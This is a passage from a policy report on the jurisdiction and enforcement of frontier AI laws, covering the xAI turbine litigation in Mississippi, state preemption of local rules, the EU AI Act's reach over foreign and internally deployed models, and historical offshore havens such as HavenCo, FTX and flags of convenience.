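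On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case and dismiss it. It submitted a Pentagon declaration that the military relied on xAI's model and that keeping it available was a matter of "paramount national security". Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also urged the court to protect the project. On 19 October the court ruled that the department could join the suit but could not end it on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice represents the NAACP, but the order is clear on that point.

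xAI's own attempt to end the case failed on 30 October. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Judge Debra Brown ruled that the plant wasn't exempt as a mobile source and that MDEQ's opinion didn't bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue, but it doesn't yet make xAI liable or shut anything down. The court had postponed an August hearing on whether to halt the turbines, according to Webull, a trading platform that carries news.

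Under a timetable that MDEQ and xAI agreed in July, xAI must retire the last of the turbines by 14 July 2027, and 13 may run past the original 12-month limit. The 41 permanent turbines replacing them have a permit, which the state's permit board upheld after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The NAACP had objected that the permit omitted offsets, which are matching cuts in pollution from other sources nearby.

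Mississippi does allege that xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building data center facilities in Southaven without water permits, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). The company told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million.

SB 53 would cover xAI as a frontier developer whichever side of the state line its turbines were on, because the complaint gives California as the company's principal place of business. But the dispute exposes a weakness in how SB 53 is enforced. The NAACP could go to court itself when state and federal officials both declined to require a permit, whereas only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. New York likewise leaves enforcement of its law to the state. If those officials declined to act, a neighbor, customer or rival couldn't sue in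 their place. The legislature could let private groups sue over duties that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety framework, and leave confidential incident reports to the state.

### When a state overrules its cities

Cities and counties get their powers from the state, so a legislature can take them away. Most recent fights over local authority concern data centers. Local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, and several states responded by limiting what local governments may do. Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits does not override state or local zoning, as MultiState points out.

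| State measure | What it takes from cities or counties | What escapes local control |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | AI safety, but a state rule replaces the local one |
| Texas's AI statute | Rules on the use of AI systems | AI safety, with no state frontier rule in its place |
| Montana's "right to compute" law | Limits on computing that fail a strict legal test | Potentially both safety rules and land use |
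| West Virginia's data center law | Any limit on creating data centers | Land use and local nuisances such as noise |
| Utah's military installation authority | Zoning, health and business-license rules inside its project areas | Mainly land use and local health rules |

SB 53 voids local rules on catastrophic AI risk, so San Francisco can't require Larkspur to file a stricter safety plan or let the city inspect its models. The city can still apply its building code and ordinary business taxes to the company. Few cities could hire the experts to inspect a frontier model, so California has probably lost little by keeping that work at the state level.

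SB 53's bar on city rules could do harm if it outlasted the act's other parts. If a federal court struck down the disclosure duties on First Amendment grounds but left the rest of the act standing, the bar could survive. San Francisco would then have to wait for the legislature to act, even if the city wanted to require only something the court would allow. California could avoid this by making the bar last only while the matching state duties are in force.

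Texas leaves a wider gap. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. It doesn't require developers to test for catastrophic risks or report a loss of control. The act also overrides local rules on the use of AI systems. Austin could argue that a rule on training a model isn't a rule on its use, but a separate 2023 law bars Texas cities from regulating in fields that the state's business code occupies. A developer with all its staff, chips and customers in Texas might therefore face no frontier AI law, and no city could pass one, though general criminal law and injury lawsuits would still apply. The legislature could either pass a frontier AI law or let cities act until it does.

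Montana's 2025 law limits the state's own agencies as well as its cities. Any government restriction on the private use of computers for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as compelling, but a city would also have to show that its rule went no further than necessary, and there is little evidence about rare disasters. The law does let governments act against nuisances from data centers, and it requires a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. A later Montana legislature could still pass a frontier AI law, because one legislature can't bind the next by ordinary statute.

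West Virginia's law goes further on data centers, barring counties and cities from limiting them "in any way", but it does not address AI models. The legislature justified the ban partly by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. Residents lose their say over where a data center goes and what it is like to live beside, but they keep some protection from its emissions because state and federal pollution permits still apply.

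A state can also replace local control with a new body. Utah's legislature created the Military Installation Development Authority in 2007 to develop land connected with the armed forces, and the governor appoints most of its board. Inside its project areas, the authority sets its own land-use rules, and county and city ordinances on land use, health and business licenses don't apply. Its projects have included offices at Hill Air Force Base and a hotel at a ski resort, so they aren't limited to military bases.

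A county that objected to a data center in such an area would have lost its main legal tool, and its residents couldn't vote out the people who made the decision. But the authority is part of the state government and its land isn't a federal enclave, so Utah's AI laws apply there, as would a future Utah law on frontier models. In practice, the county loses control over water, traffic and noise, which the legislature could restore by requiring the county's consent to each large project.

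## How far AI laws reach foreign developers and unreleased models

The newest AI laws cover sellers wherever they are based, so a developer can rarely sell a model in a market without falling under that market's rules. Developers that sell nothing can avoid the rules more easily. A company that keeps a model for its own staff, or a foreign group that publishes trained parameters for free, may trigger no rule or have nothing that regulators can seize. The EU's AI Act is a good test case because its drafters tried hard to cover foreign companies.

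### What brings a foreign company under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Its frontier duties, such as evaluating a model and reporting serious incidents, apply only to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market.

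Placing on the market means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. For models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples that include online access, a mobile app and an upload to a public repository. If Larkspur, the hypothetical San Francisco developer, sells access to customers in Paris, the act covers the company even if all its chips and employees are in the United States.

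A developer can avoid the EU's duties for model providers by clearly excluding the EU. Suppose a developer called Larkspur sells its model only to Americans, and a Boston company builds the model into accounting software that it sells in Germany. Larkspur is the model's provider in Germany unless it has unequivocally ruled out European use, including use inside other companies' products. If it has, the Boston company becomes the provider and may be unable to perform the duties that follow, which include documenting the training of a model it didn't train. The Commission could fix this by telling such companies not to sell in the EU until they have the developer's documentation.

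The other two triggers apply to systems. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a user for first use in the EU, or uses it there itself. An American bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its Frankfurt branch is therefore covered, even if it never sells the tool.

The act also applies to foreign providers and users of a system when its output is used in the EU. Recital 22, part of the act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor to process data with a high-risk system and send back the results. The recital covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that it is used there. If a consultant in Chicago writes a report with Larkspur's chatbot and a client forwards it to Madrid, Article 2 read literally would cover Larkspur, but a court would probably follow the recital and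 find that it doesn't. Either way, this rule adds little oversight of frontier models, because it doesn't impose the act's model duties.

### Representatives, fines and dates

A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Under Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative checks the provider's technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warns regulators but leaves them without their contact inside the EU. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

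The European Commission's power to enforce the model duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model, require safety measures, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the model duties, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate.

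The European Commission says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and may use its formal powers when those aren't enough. Outsiders will probably see few formal cases at first. Companies that build on another firm's model can also raise problems through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

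The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a law firm's alert, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delays the rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, but it doesn't delay the frontier duties. It also gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the three triggers unchanged, so any way around them that worked in 2025 still works.

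### The American presumption

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over misleading figures from its mortgage business in Florida. The Supreme Court rejected the suit. Some of the alleged deception took place in Florida, but the securities law dealt with purchases and sales, and these had happened abroad.

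*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress clearly extended the statute to foreign conduct. If not, it asks whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), an Oklahoma manufacturer had won about $96 million, mostly for foreign sales, from former European distributors that copied its branding. All nine justices threw out the award. Five ruled that the trademark law covers only infringing use in American commerce, even if foreign sales confuse American buyers.

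If Congress passed a frontier AI law that didn't mention foreign conduct, a Singaporean developer would probably have to comply when it sold a model to Americans. But the developer could argue that the law didn't apply to its tests or internal use of the model in Singapore. Congress could settle the question with one sentence extending the law's duties to foreign training and internal use of any model sold in the United States.

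These cases interpret federal statutes, so they don't directly limit SB 53. The California law defines a frontier developer by compute and adds a revenue test for large ones, so a company can qualify wherever it is based. However, California courts similarly presume that the state's own laws don't apply outside its borders, and the Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court considered where the company had failed to pay its workers as well as where its managers had set the pay policy. A company breaks SB 53 mainly by failing to publish a document or to notify a state office. A court would probably find enough of a link to California if the company sold its model to Californians.

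New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This limit excludes some foreign developers, but it also lets them know without a lawsuit whether the law applies to them. California could add a similar clause.

### Staying formally outside the rules

Companies can also arrange their business so that a law's wording doesn't cover them. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for weaknesses in the AI Act before others exploit them, as security testers do with software. They call tactics that obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose "avoision". They include only tactics that also benefit the company, and sort them by how much of the act the company would escape.

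| Aim | Possible tactic | Earlier parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the act | Put a person or ordinary software abroad between the AI and its European users | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that EU rules on genetic modification missed |
| Qualify for an exemption | Label commercial work as research, or publish a model under a nominally open license | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
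| Fall into a lighter category | Make a smaller model that imitates a large one but stays under 10^25 operations | Chrysler designed a car that counted as a light truck under environmental rules |

Much of the evidence comes from parallels, because the act was too new in 2025 to have produced many documented cases. The parallels make the tactics plausible but don't show how often companies will use them. One suggested tactic, moving servers out of the EU, looks weak under the act, because its triggers depend on where a company is established, where it supplies a system and where people use the output. Google once argued that an Illinois law on biometric data didn't apply to processing on remote servers, but the judge let the lawsuit continue.

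Yew and colleagues attribute much of the motive for these tactics to cost, citing an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. For a frontier developer with €20 billion in revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue, far below the maximum fine of 3%. Frontier companies would more likely use these tactics to avoid delay or disclosure than to save money, though small companies have a stronger financial reason.

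Putting a person abroad between the AI and its users works as a way around the EU AI Act only because the drafting is vague. Suppose a bank in Lyon sends 2,000 job applications to a contractor in Tbilisi, Georgia. The contractor's software scores every applicant, an employee reads the scores and types a shortlist of 40 names, and only the shortlist goes back to Lyon. If the contractor had sent the scores, Recital 22 of the Act would clearly cover the arrangement. Instead, the contractor can argue that the shortlist is an employee's decision and that the bank never used the AI's output. If the employee nearly always picks the 40 highest scores, applicants face the same risk of bias as if the bank had received the scores, but the contractor could claim that it had no duty to test the software.

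Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers state that the act still covers such arrangements. A workable rule would count output as used in the EU whenever it materially influences a decision about a person there, no matter who passes the decision on. The loophole may also be smaller than they suggest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German agency, could itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if lenders relied on it heavily. Judges who take that view would probably disregard the role of the employee in Tbilisi too. The bank would have to follow data-protection law in any case.

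### Covered, but out of reach

A law can apply to a foreign company even when officials can't enforce it against that company. Courts in EU countries will collect a European Commission fine from money and property there, but American courts generally won't collect a foreign government's fine. The Commission therefore has more leverage over a company that has assets, staff or customers in Europe, or that takes payments through European firms.

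Suppose a Singapore company earns €5 million a year in profit from European subscribers and has no office or bank account in the EU. The Commission fines it €15 million. Paying would cost three years of European profit, so the company might prefer to leave. If it kept selling without paying, the Commission would need help from others. Its powers over model providers don't include ordering payment companies to cut one off. For AI systems, EU product law lets national regulators get access to a website blocked as a last resort against a serious risk. EU lawmakers could give the Commission the same power to have access to models blocked.

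| Situation | Does the act's model regime cover the developer? | Whom European officials can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur sells access in Paris and has an office in Dublin | Yes | Larkspur, through its office and bank accounts |
| The Singapore company sells online and has no European office | Yes | Its representative, if it appointed one, and its business customers |
| Larkspur excludes the EU, but the Boston company sells software there | No, the Boston company is the provider | The Boston company's customers and any European assets |
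| Larkspur uses a model only in San Francisco | Probably not | Nobody |
| A foreign company publishes a model's weights and has nothing in Europe | Yes, if this is a commercial activity | The website that hosts the file, and businesses that use it |

The fourth and fifth situations matter most for dangerous models, because nobody needs to sell a model to be harmed by it.

### Models that never leave the company

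Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, so their strongest model may be one that outsiders can't see. A company could decide that a model was too dangerous to release and keep it for its own staff. Most of the AI Act's duties would then never begin, so a decision made for safety would reduce oversight of a model that may still be dangerous.

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use can be riskier than public use, partly because companies often give researchers versions trained to comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do on a company's servers. No customers, journalists or outside researchers are there to notice when something goes wrong. Internal use can go on for months before release. Pistillo (2025)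 notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before it was released.

The AI Act's duties begin before release if a company plans to sell a model in Europe. The European Commission wants developers to estimate a model's training compute before the main run starts. A provider that expects to exceed 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The EU's voluntary code of practice also commits signatories to assessing systemic risks throughout development. Legal doubt mostly concerns models that a company never intends to sell.

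Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act can cover some unreleased models. If a company gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding assistant built on its own model, it has supplied an AI system for its own use in the EU and so put it into service. Recital 97 treats a company's own model as placed on the market once it is part of a system the company puts into service. On this reading, the act's duties for models apply even though nobody outside the company has used the model.

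Recital 97 of the EU AI Act excludes a model used only for a company's internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that decides which European customers get refunds would probably fall under the act, while one that organizes the company's own files wouldn't. It's unclear whether the act would cover a model that writes code for the company's next public model.

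Two research exemptions complicate the argument. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) arguably covers only work done before a model's internal deployment, so Larkspur couldn't rely on it once its engineers were using the assistant every day. This reading is sensible, because otherwise a company could call years of daily use "testing". Article 2(6) is the harder problem, since the most worrying internal use, having a model design its successors, is also the easiest to describe as scientific research. The Commission could state in its guidelines that building a commercial model is not solely scientific research, but courts could disagree, so an amendment would be safer.

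Even that would do nothing if all the engineers were in San Francisco and Larkspur never used the model or its output in the EU. California would then have to provide the oversight.

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, so it applies even to models that are never released. A large developer must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months unless it chooses another schedule. Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in the law. For example, a developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the statute doesn't define the word. If Larkspur let 30 of its 2,000 employees use a model that could change the company's main code, it could claim that this use wasn't extensive.

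The schedule is also slow for models that change constantly. If Larkspur updated an internal model every week, it would go through 13 versions between quarterly summaries, and the law doesn't specify which changes require an earlier summary. The state receives summaries, not test results, and has no independent way to check them, whereas nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site.

California could define extensive use by what a model is allowed to do, covering, for example, any model that can change code or start a training run without a person's approval. The state could also give its Office of Emergency Services the right to see the underlying tests. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill that Kwon and Casper also examined, would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but its penalties would apply only to models released outside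 the company.

California's rule also depends on some link to the state. If a laboratory in Singapore built a model for its own use and sold nothing in Europe or the United States, only Singapore could require it to report a loss of control.

### Open-weight models published abroad

A foreign company that publishes a model's weights for free can still be placing it on the EU market, because the EU AI Act covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. A university or a group of hobbyists might argue that it has no commercial activity. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that open-source developers must meet all the act's duties for model developers if their model poses systemic risk. Still, a developer with no business or assets in Europe loses little by ignoring those duties. The Commission can ask it to withdraw the model, but copies already downloaded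 will keep working.

Some developers have tried to exclude Europe through their licenses. In 2024 Meta withheld the rights to its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people living in the EU and companies based there. It still let Europeans use products containing the models, so the license would probably fail the Commission's test for a clear exclusion. A stricter license could pass. A European start-up that ignored it and built a product on the model would then become the model's provider.

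People who modify a model usually escape the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines generally count someone as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Larkspur's hypothetical model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that would be 10^26 operations. But removing a model's safety training can take as few as ten training examples, according to research that Gomes cites, so someone can make a model much more dangerous without taking on any of these duties. The Commission could close this gap by also treating anyone who publishes a version without the original safeguards as a provider, however little compute they used.

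Users may then be the only people the law can reach. A company in the EU that uses a downloaded model has to follow the act's rules for business users, though most of those concern high-risk systems. They don't cover individuals using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If someone in Lyon attacks a hospital's network with a downloaded model, French computer-crime law applies, but the police will usually learn of the attack only afterward.

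The developer's home government could act earlier, but its rules may not cover exports. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover a Chinese laboratory that published a model only for foreign users. China could extend its safety checks to any model a Chinese company publishes, wherever the users are. California's SB 53 might cover the same laboratory if Californians downloaded the model, but the state would have no practical way to collect a penalty.

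The US government has broader power under Commerce Department rules that let it ban transactions involving risky technology from countries it lists as foreign adversaries. It used them in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. It could probably use them to bar American companies from hosting or using a particular Chinese model, but it couldn't delete private copies.

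Hosting sites are easier to regulate than developers or users. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the best-known open-weight models, has offices in New York and Paris. Lawmakers could require such sites to check that a model above the compute threshold has a published safety report before listing it. This would reach foreign developers who want businesses to adopt their models, because businesses want a convenient and lawful source. It would do less to stop people who intend harm, since they can share the file directly, as users did with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Only the country where the developer works can reliably stop a dangerous model's first release, so other governments would need its agreement before the file is public.

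## What happened to earlier offshore havens

A foreign company can ignore a regulator that has no power over it, but most businesses need customers, banks and suppliers in countries that do regulate. Data hosts, bookmakers, crypto exchanges, a private city and shipowners have all tried to work from places with lighter rules. Most of them ended up closed, fined or without legal status within about ten years. Shipowners did much better. They began registering ships abroad a century ago to avoid their own countries' laws, and most of the world's merchant tonnage now sails under a foreign flag.

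### HavenCo on Sealand

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs moved servers onto Sealand, a wartime antiaircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. The entrepreneurs' company, HavenCo, offered to host services that other countries banned, such as online casinos, and data that their courts could demand, such as confidential company records. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs the history from British government files, company documents and the founders' accounts.

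The legal case for Sealand was already weak when HavenCo arrived. A British court had acquitted Bates of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform stood outside British waters, which then extended three miles. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to twelve miles, and it has treated Sealand as British territory since. A tax official repeated that position to reporters in 2000, but Britain never tried to close HavenCo.

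HavenCo failed without Britain shutting it down. It never had more than about a dozen customers, mostly gambling sites. A casino with servers at sea still had to collect money from gamblers on land, so HavenCo solved only a small part of its customers' legal problem. Grimmelmann finds that the dot-com crash did more than any government to cut the platform's network links. As the company struggled, Sealand allegedly nationalized it, and HavenCo's website disappeared in 2008.

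HavenCo's founders left Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, partly because they worried that the law there would change, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a blog post drawn from Grimmelmann's study. On Sealand, the only government was the Bates family. HavenCo could not have asked a British court for protection without conceding that British law applied. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed "not from too much law but from too little".

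No government attacked HavenCo, so its failure is weak evidence of what a government could have done. The case of a pirate radio ship is more informative. In 1987 American officials arrested Allan Weiner for broadcasting from a Honduran-flagged ship off Long Island. He returned in 1988 under Sealand's flag, and the government served him with a restraining order within three days of his first broadcast. The court could easily reach him because he had also registered the ship in Maine.

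### Online betting from Antigua

The Wire Act of 1961 makes it a federal crime for a betting business to take sports bets by telephone across state or national borders. Jay Cohen, a trader from San Francisco, tried to avoid the law by co-founding the World Sports Exchange in Antigua, which licensed bookmakers. American customers deposited at least $300 and then bet by phone or online. The company collected about $5.3 million from them in one fifteen-month period.

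FBI agents in New York opened accounts with Cohen's betting company in Antigua and placed bets, and prosecutors charged him in 1998. He returned to the United States to fight the case and argued that the betting took place in Antigua, where it was legal. In *United States v. Cohen* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and 21-month sentence. The Wire Act has an exception for betting information sent between two places where the betting is legal, but New York, where the callers were, didn't allow it. Cohen's partners stayed in Antigua, and the company kept taking bets until 2013.

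Because the United States could not arrest every bookmaker in the Caribbean, Congress targeted their payments in 2006. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act forbids gambling businesses to accept card payments, transfers or checks for illegal online bets, and under the act regulators required banks and card networks to block them. Shares in PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar and listed in London, fell 58% in a day. The company left the American market and in 2009 paid $105 million to settle with prosecutors. PokerStars, on the Isle of Man, kept its American players. In 2011 prosecutors accused it of disguising their payments as purchases from fake online shops, and it settled for $731 million the next year.

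Antigua defended its industry at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. In 2005 the organization's appeals body accepted that the American bans protected public morals, but ruled that the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, because a federal horse racing law seemed to let American companies take bets remotely. Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. Antigua could retaliate by suspending protection of American copyrights and patents, but it had not done so more than a decade after getting final permission. By Antigua's account, jobs in its gambling industry fell from about 4,000 to fewer than 500.

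### FTX and Binance

Crypto exchanges hold customers' money and match buyers with sellers. Companies that do this usually have to follow rules on licensing, separate customer accounts and money laundering checks. FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, after the Bahamas passed a law specifically for digital assets. It kept Americans off its main exchange, at least officially, and served them through a smaller American company.

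The Bahamas licensed and supervised FTX, but its regulator froze the local company's assets only on 10 November 2022, two days after customer withdrawals stopped. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm spend customers' deposits. Bahamian police arrested him in December at the request of the United States, and he was in New York nine days later. The judge rejected his argument that American fraud law didn't cover foreign customers of a foreign exchange. American investors and lenders had put in money, and much of it had passed through American banks. A jury convicted him in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The judge put customers' losses at about $8 billion, though the bankruptcy later recovered enough to repay most customers the value of their accounts when FTX failed.

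Binance avoided basing itself in any country. It began in China in 2017, left within months and for years declined to name a headquarters. American law still applied to it because it served American customers. Binance told the public that it blocked Americans while helping its largest American traders to stay. Its automatic order matching also arranged at least $898 million of trades between Americans and people in Iran, which American sanctions forbid. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, roughly three times the $1.35 billion in fees that, according to a related settlement, it had earned from American customers.

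American regulators ended Binance's evasion without destroying the company, which accepted outside monitors and later obtained a license in Abu Dhabi. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, which shows that the enforcing government can also lose interest in enforcement.

### Próspera in Honduras

Honduras amended its constitution in 2013 to allow zones with their own rules. The Supreme Court had struck down an earlier version in October 2012, and Congress dismissed four of the judges two months later. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article strongly opposed to the zones, describes them as having autonomy over taxes, customs, courts, labor and policing. A government-appointed committee supervised the zones.

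Próspera, on the island of Roatán, used these powers to offer low taxes, rules based on common law and its own arbitration center. Its developer, Honduras Próspera, planned to earn money from land and from fees for governing. The company raised more than $166 million, according to its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument against Honduras. Próspera's customers included medical firms, one of which offered a gene therapy that American regulators had not approved.

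The developer, Honduras Próspera, believed it had 50 years of protection. The zone law itself promised investors at least ten years after any repeal. Honduras had also promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years in a treaty, and the company argues that other treaty terms extended the same promise to Americans. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 on a promise to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022 but never finished amending the constitution. In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework had been unconstitutional from the start, which also removed the legal basis for what the zone had already done. Honduras Próspera calls the court stacked and the ruling flawed.

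The company had by then taken Honduras to the World Bank's arbitration center, ICSID, under a trade agreement with the United States. It first claimed $10.775 billion, about 30% of what Honduras produces in a year. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* quotes the company's lawyer as saying that Honduras could avoid paying by honoring the 50-year promise. In January 2026, Simson's *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (2026) reported that the company had reduced its claim to $1.6 billion, although IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) was still using the higher figure in April.

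The reduction came from a different way of valuing the business. The company's experts valued the business plan at $10.6 billion, assuming the company could have carried it out. They then estimated that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and was actually worth $63.7 million, leaving $1.63 billion in damages. The company would rather get its rights back than receive damages.

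Honduras tried to avoid arbitration as well as the claim itself. In 2024 it took its first steps to leave ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration body (Reuters, *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body*, 2024), but leaving doesn't end cases that have already begun. The tribunal ruled that the investors did not have to go through Honduran courts first (Law360, *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim*, 2025). In April 2026 it also refused to hear Honduras's objections separately from the main case (Mealey's, *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal*, 2026). A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID treaty again in March. Membership took effect on 16 August (Mason, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026).

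The change of president has not restored the zone's legal status. Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, describes the zones as legally void. Próspera still operates, and in July it announced a partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). In September the government's chief lawyer filed a criminal complaint against two men linked to the zone, one of whom had been sworn in as its "civil prosecutor". Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera por traición*, says that the alleged crimes are treason and usurping public office, and that the arbitrators planned to inspect the investments in October. Próspera proposed talks the day after the complaint, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo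 con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

The arbitration could matter to AI regulation even if Próspera never hosts a frontier model. A country that promises a zone's investors its rules won't change for 50 years may have to pay damages if it later adds an AI safety rule. A host government could avoid this by excluding public safety laws from the promise.

### Flags of convenience

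A ship is generally subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners to Panama's registry so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Shipowners then used foreign registries to avoid taxes, union wages and rules on hiring crews. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with American help, and a company in Virginia runs it today. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's cargo capacity.

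Governments first tried to stop shipowners from using flags of convenience by regulating ship registration. A 1958 treaty required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but didn't define the term. A 1986 United Nations convention would have defined it, but too few countries joined for the convention to take effect.

Port inspections worked better. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under Liberia's flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tons of oil. French claimants sued the owner's parent company in Chicago and eventually collected about $200 million. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at its ports. Inspectors apply international safety standards even if the flag state hasn't adopted them. They can hold a ship until its owner repairs it, and repeated failures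 can get it banned. In recent years about one inspection in 25 has led to a ship being detained.

The European authorities also rank flags by their ships' records, and a bad rank brings more inspections. This gives registries a commercial reason to turn away dangerous ships, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands are now on the list of the best performers. Inspections did much less about tax, which owners still avoid by registering abroad. Inspectors also can't check a ship that stays away from their ports. Hundreds of old tankers carry Russian oil under lax or false flags. The EU had banned about 600 of them from its ports by the end of 2025, but a tanker sailing from Russia to India doesn't need to stop in Europe.

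### Why some havens lasted

| Haven | What it needed from abroad | Whether the host protected it | How easily outsiders could see the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HavenCo | Network links and casino operators | No, Sealand allegedly took it over | Little harm to see |
| Antigua's bookmakers | American gamblers and their banks | Yes, as far as the WTO | Easily, since agents could place bets |
| FTX | Investors, lenders, banks and depositors | Until customers' money was missing | Hardly at all before it collapsed |
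| Binance | American traders | It had no fixed host | Partly, through trading records |
| Próspera | Foreign investors and residents | Until the 2021 election | The dispute was mostly about sovereignty |
| Ship registries | Entry to foreign ports | Yes, for the fees | Easily, through spills and inspections |

All of these havens depended on foreign customers or services, which made them vulnerable to pressure from foreign governments, but that alone didn't bring them down. The ship registries lasted because governments that could have closed their ports to the ships had reasons not to. American and European companies owned many of the ships, and cheap shipping benefited everyone who traded. Those governments were willing to make the ships safer, but not to abolish the registries. The gambling companies had no comparable political support in Washington.

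A supportive host government gave offshore businesses only limited protection. Antigua fought for its bookmakers for ten years and won its case, but American banks could still refuse their payments. The Bahamas handed over FTX's founder within weeks. In Honduras, by contrast, the country's own institutions could remove the zone's legal basis.

The visibility of the harm to outsiders mostly affected how soon anyone acted. An inspector can find a cracked hull before the ship sinks, but FTX's customers learned that their deposits were gone only when they tried to withdraw them. Safety failures inside an AI company are more like the FTX case because they are hard to see from outside. A host that licensed a developer without examining its models could be as surprised as the Bahamas was.

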